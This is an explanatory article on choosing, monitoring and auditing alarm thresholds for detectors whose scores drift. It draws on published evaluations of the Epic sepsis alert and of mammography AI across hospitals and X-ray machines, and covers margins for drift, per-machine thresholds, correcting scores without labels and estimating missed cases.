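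A team can also prepare for drift by setting the threshold more strictly than its limit requires. For example, a team with an FPR limit of 5% could set the threshold at an FPR of 1%. If scores are normally distributed, the FPR would then stay within the limit until the scores of non-failures rose by 0.68 standard deviations. In the study of harmful prompts, this stricter threshold would have kept the FPR within the limit on Llama-3 despite the drift. On the other three language models, the FPR would have been 8% to 10% instead of 24% to 27%.

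The margin lowers the TPR of the detector in the worked example from 64% to 37% even without drift, and to 20% if the scores later fall by 0.5. A confidence level such as Gao's 95% provides no margin of this kind, because it allows only for chance in the calibration sample. To decide how much drift to allow for, a team can leave out one environment, agent or group of users at a time, set the threshold on the rest, and see how much the FPR changes on the one left out.

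## Records from detectors in use

Hospitals have published the fullest records of how detectors with a fixed threshold perform in use. Most concern alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, or software that looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). In these records, a patient with the disease corresponds to a failure. A false alarm takes up a clinician's time or brings a healthy woman back for more tests.

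### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to hospitals. The first version of its sepsis model, released in 2018, gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the sepsis cases. Its TPR was 33%, its FPR 17% and its precision 12%.

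According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, but the model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. If the ROC curve is concave, this AUROC limits J to 0.26 at any threshold. J was 0.16 at the threshold of 6, so a better threshold could have raised it only a little, by at most 0.10.

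The alert also did worst on the patients who most needed it, those with sepsis whom clinicians were slow to treat. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the alert missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The alert therefore flagged about 21% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians were slow to treat, barely more than the 17% of patients without sepsis whom it flagged.

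Epic replied that the right threshold depends on who receives the alert. It recommends a low threshold for a rapid response team and a higher one for attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is a sound argument about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases, but it doesn't answer the finding about AUROC. Part of the disagreement comes from how each side counts sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis began.

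A detector's measured performance can depend greatly on when its scores are taken. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 patients at the same hospital system. When the researchers counted scores from every stage of the stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. Late scores can reflect tests and treatments that doctors order because they already suspect sepsis, so an alert based on them gives doctors little new information.

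*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports results from Houston at the same threshold of 6. The alert appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 visits (4.9%), and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis at some point, a precision of 31%. When an alert counted as correct only within six hours of sepsis, precision fell to 7.6% and the TPR was 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

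### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using scores from live use in 227,091 visits to four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

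| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | FPR | Precision | Visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 19% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 5% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site. The old model's AUROC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. All four health systems had tuned the new model locally, but the threshold that gave the same TPR still ranged from 14 to 37. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon but lower precision, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

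The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour until a count is available. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers Michigan's TPR to 42%.

Precision depends heavily on whether it is calculated per patient or per score. Clinicians would have to evaluate four to eight alerts to find one case of sepsis over a whole hospital stay, and 24 to 69 to find one that would begin within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap at a threshold of 25. AUROC was 0.86 and precision 14.5% when each stay counted once, but 0.62 and about 4% when each score was counted separately. Staff who answer every alert experience the lower precision.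 The per-stay and per-score figures correspond to the per-rollout and per-step rates of a robot detector.

A detector with an excellent AUROC still raises many false alarms when the disease is rare. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* followed another alert for 15 months in an emergency department. Its AUROC was 0.953. The hospital had set the threshold in advance at a predicted probability of 5%, which gave a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 4.7%. Precision was only 5.8%, with a median of about ten false alarms a day. If the probabilities had been calibrated, patients just above the threshold would have had a 5% risk and the rest a higher one, so a precision as low as 5.8% suggests that the model overstated the risk.

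### Mammograms from new machines

In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and the screening service recalls a woman for more tests if they find something suspicious. Researchers in Scotland ran Mia, a commercial detector, on 55,916 past screenings from 2016 to 2019. Its AUROC was 0.95, but at the vendor's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

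The vendor then set a new threshold on part of the Scottish data. This revealed that Mia's monthly recall rate had jumped from 8–13% to 24–39% when the X-ray machines received a software update. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate did not jump. With separate thresholds for the two versions of the X-ray software, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

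In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with Google's detector, which they ran alongside normal care at two London screening services without letting it affect any decision. They had set a threshold for each service on older data, aiming for the highest TPR within limits the service could handle. After about two weeks, the detector was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

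Few outcomes were known by then, so the team used the recall rate as a proxy. This works for false alarms because cancer is rare in screening. If 0.8% of women have cancer, a recall rate of 11.3% means that the FPR is at least 10.6%, however many cancers the detector catches. The target was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold met this target at one service (6.7% against 4.7%) but not at the other (10% against 4.7%). AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the live data, so it did not reveal the problem.

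Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes over the eight years between the datasets, including newer machines, stricter human readers and a different mix of patients. Even in their older data, the recall rate was 10.9% on a newer model of machine, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor.

### Youden thresholds for each machine

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied Youden's rule to a commercial detector's scores on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. They first chose a single threshold of 23 for all the machines, then a separate threshold for each machine.

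| Machine | Cancers | Shared threshold: TPR / FPR | Own threshold | Own threshold: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% / 23.1% | 37 | 87.8% / 12.4% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% / 4.6% | 16 | 77.1% / 8.0% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% / 22.4% | 30 | 90.5% / 16.9% |

Separate thresholds cut the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more cancers. The reduction in false alarms is too large to be chance, but the gain in TPR could be. Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same women because they had too few cancers to split the data. On the GE machine, detecting or missing a single cancer changes the TPR by almost five percentage points.

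Because Youden's rule bases the weight of a miss on the base rate, one missed cancer counts as much as about 158 false alarms on Siemens and 244 on GE.

This was a simulation on past data and did not test another rule. No record here compares Youden's rule with a different threshold rule in live use. Google's team reset its threshold by recall rate, and Wong, Currey and colleagues compared hospitals at a fixed TPR. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* set one threshold to match the average sensitivity of human first readers and another to match their average specificity, but it also used past mammograms. A service could compare rules without disturbing patients by silently applying each threshold to the same incoming scores. Finding out which rule leads to better care would require a trial in which clinicians act on the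 alarms.

### Aligning scores without labels

When a new machine shifts the scores, a service may have to wait years for enough confirmed cancers to choose a new threshold. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that needs no diagnoses. It works in three steps:

1. Collect scores from the old machine and from the new one, and calculate for each machine the share of cases at or below every score.
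2. Fit a curve of straight segments that matches each new-machine score to the old-machine score with the same share of cases below it.
3. Convert every later score from the new machine with this curve, then apply the old threshold.

Suppose 90% of cases score below 0.30 on the old machine and 90% score below 0.50 on the new one. The method converts a new score of 0.50 to 0.30, so a threshold of 0.30 again flags 10% of cases. The AUROC stays the same.

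Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on mammograms from three unfamiliar makes of scanner, using a threshold that made sensitivity and specificity equal on the original scanner. On one make, J rose from 0.295 to 0.651 after the correction. On the other two it hardly changed (from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640), although the correction largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 unlabelled cases from a new scanner were enough for a good correction.

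The method holds the share of flagged cases constant, like an alarm quota for each scanner, so it assumes that disease is equally common among patients scanned on the old and new machines. If disease is more common among those scanned on the new one, the threshold becomes too strict, as it does when a team resets a fixed-FPR threshold on unlabelled cases. The method also can't help if cancers are harder to tell from healthy tissue in the new images. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can investigate. This advice would apply to London, where the patients and human readers had changed along with the machines.

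### Silent cases that nobody checks

People usually investigate alarms and leave the other cases alone, so they don't find most of a live detector's misses. In the table of 1,000 cases at the start, the detector caught 80 failures and missed 20, so its true TPR is 80%. If reviewers check only the alarms, they find only the failures it caught, and its TPR appears to be 100%. If users also report five of the misses, it appears to be 94%. The measured precision is still correct, because it depends only on the alarms.

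In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran Mia silently for eight months in a Birmingham screening service. They reviewed the cases that Mia, the human readers or both had recalled. This can reveal cancers that only Mia or only the readers missed, but a cancer that both missed would be found only later.

Long follow-up can greatly lower a detector's measured TPR. In the older data from five British services, Google's detector caught 91.3% of the 876 cancers that screening had found at the time. Kelly and colleagues then followed the women for 39 months, which added 336 cancers diagnosed between screenings and 789 found at the next one. The detector had flagged about a quarter of these later cancers, so its overall TPR was 54.1%. Some of them may have been invisible or absent at the first screening, and no detector could have caught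 those. The first human reader's TPR, measured the same way, was 43.7%, so comparing the two is more informative than either figure alone.

### Alarms that prevent the failure

When operators respond to a correct alarm and prevent the failure, the alarm can look false in the records. Suppose operators respond to all 170 alarms in the table of 1,000 cases and prevent half of the 80 failures that the detector caught. The records would then show 40 failures with an alarm and 20 without. Precision would appear to be 24% instead of 47%, and the TPR 67% instead of 80%. Both figures fall further as operators prevent more of the failures that the detector catches.

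Resetting a Youden threshold from such records makes the problem worse by setting the threshold too low. In the worked example with normally distributed scores and a base rate of 1%, Youden's threshold is 1. If operators prevent half of the failures that score above it, too large a share of the recorded failures have low scores, and Youden's rule gives a threshold of 0.73. The FPR rises from 16% to 23%, although neither the detector nor the cases have changed.

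In medicine, an alarm can also prompt actions that cause it to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients for whom clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so some patients may have met the definition partly because the model flagged them. The researchers point out that the recorded rate of sepsis changed little at all four health systems, which makes a large effect less likely. But the earlier rate was measured while the old model was already sending alerts.

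Running the detector silently before launch avoids both problems, because nobody acts on its scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test the two models silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for care. After launch, a team can withhold a small random share of alarms and record what happens. Withholding alarms is reasonable when the worst outcome is a dropped plastic cup, but rarely when it is untreated sepsis.

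### Monitoring and auditing a threshold

The alarm rate is available immediately and can reveal a large shift within days. If a service screens 150 women a week and normally flags 10% of them, it expects 15 alarms a week, with a standard deviation of about four. A rise to 30%, as in Scotland, would produce about 45. Tracking a human reader's alarm rate on the same cases also helps, because if only the detector's rate jumps, a change in the scores is more likely than a change in the patients.

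The distribution of all the scores can show a problem that is not visible in the total number of alarms. In the Swiss data, the median score was 10 on the Siemens machine and 3 on the Philips one. Blum and colleagues report that the screening programme and its radiologists had not known about this difference. Charting the scores separately for each machine would have shown it before any outcomes were available.

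Reviewing a random sample of alarms gives the precision, but only an audit of silent cases can estimate the TPR. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 cases and raises 1,700 alarms, 800 of which turn out to be real. The team then checks 400 of the 8,300 silent cases at random and finds 10 failures, or 2.5%. The estimated number of misses is 2.5% of 8,300, or about 208, and the estimated TPR is

800/(800 + 208) = 79%.

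With only 10 failures found, the 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 100 to 380, so the TPR could be from 68% to 89%. The FPR is much more certain, at about 10% throughout that range, because the team has checked every alarm. Even if an audit of 299 random silent cases finds no failures, there could still be about 80 misses, by the same calculation that required 299 non-failures for a 1% limit.

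A team can find more misses for the same effort by checking more of the cases just below the threshold. In the worked example at Youden's threshold, silent cases with scores above 0 contain 86% of the misses but make up only 41% of the silent cases. If the team checks 300 of the roughly 3,400 cases in that band and 100 of the other 4,950, each miss found in the band represents about 11 misses, and each one found below it represents about 50. The team still needs to sample the low scores, because a new kind of failure may score no higher than an ordinary success.
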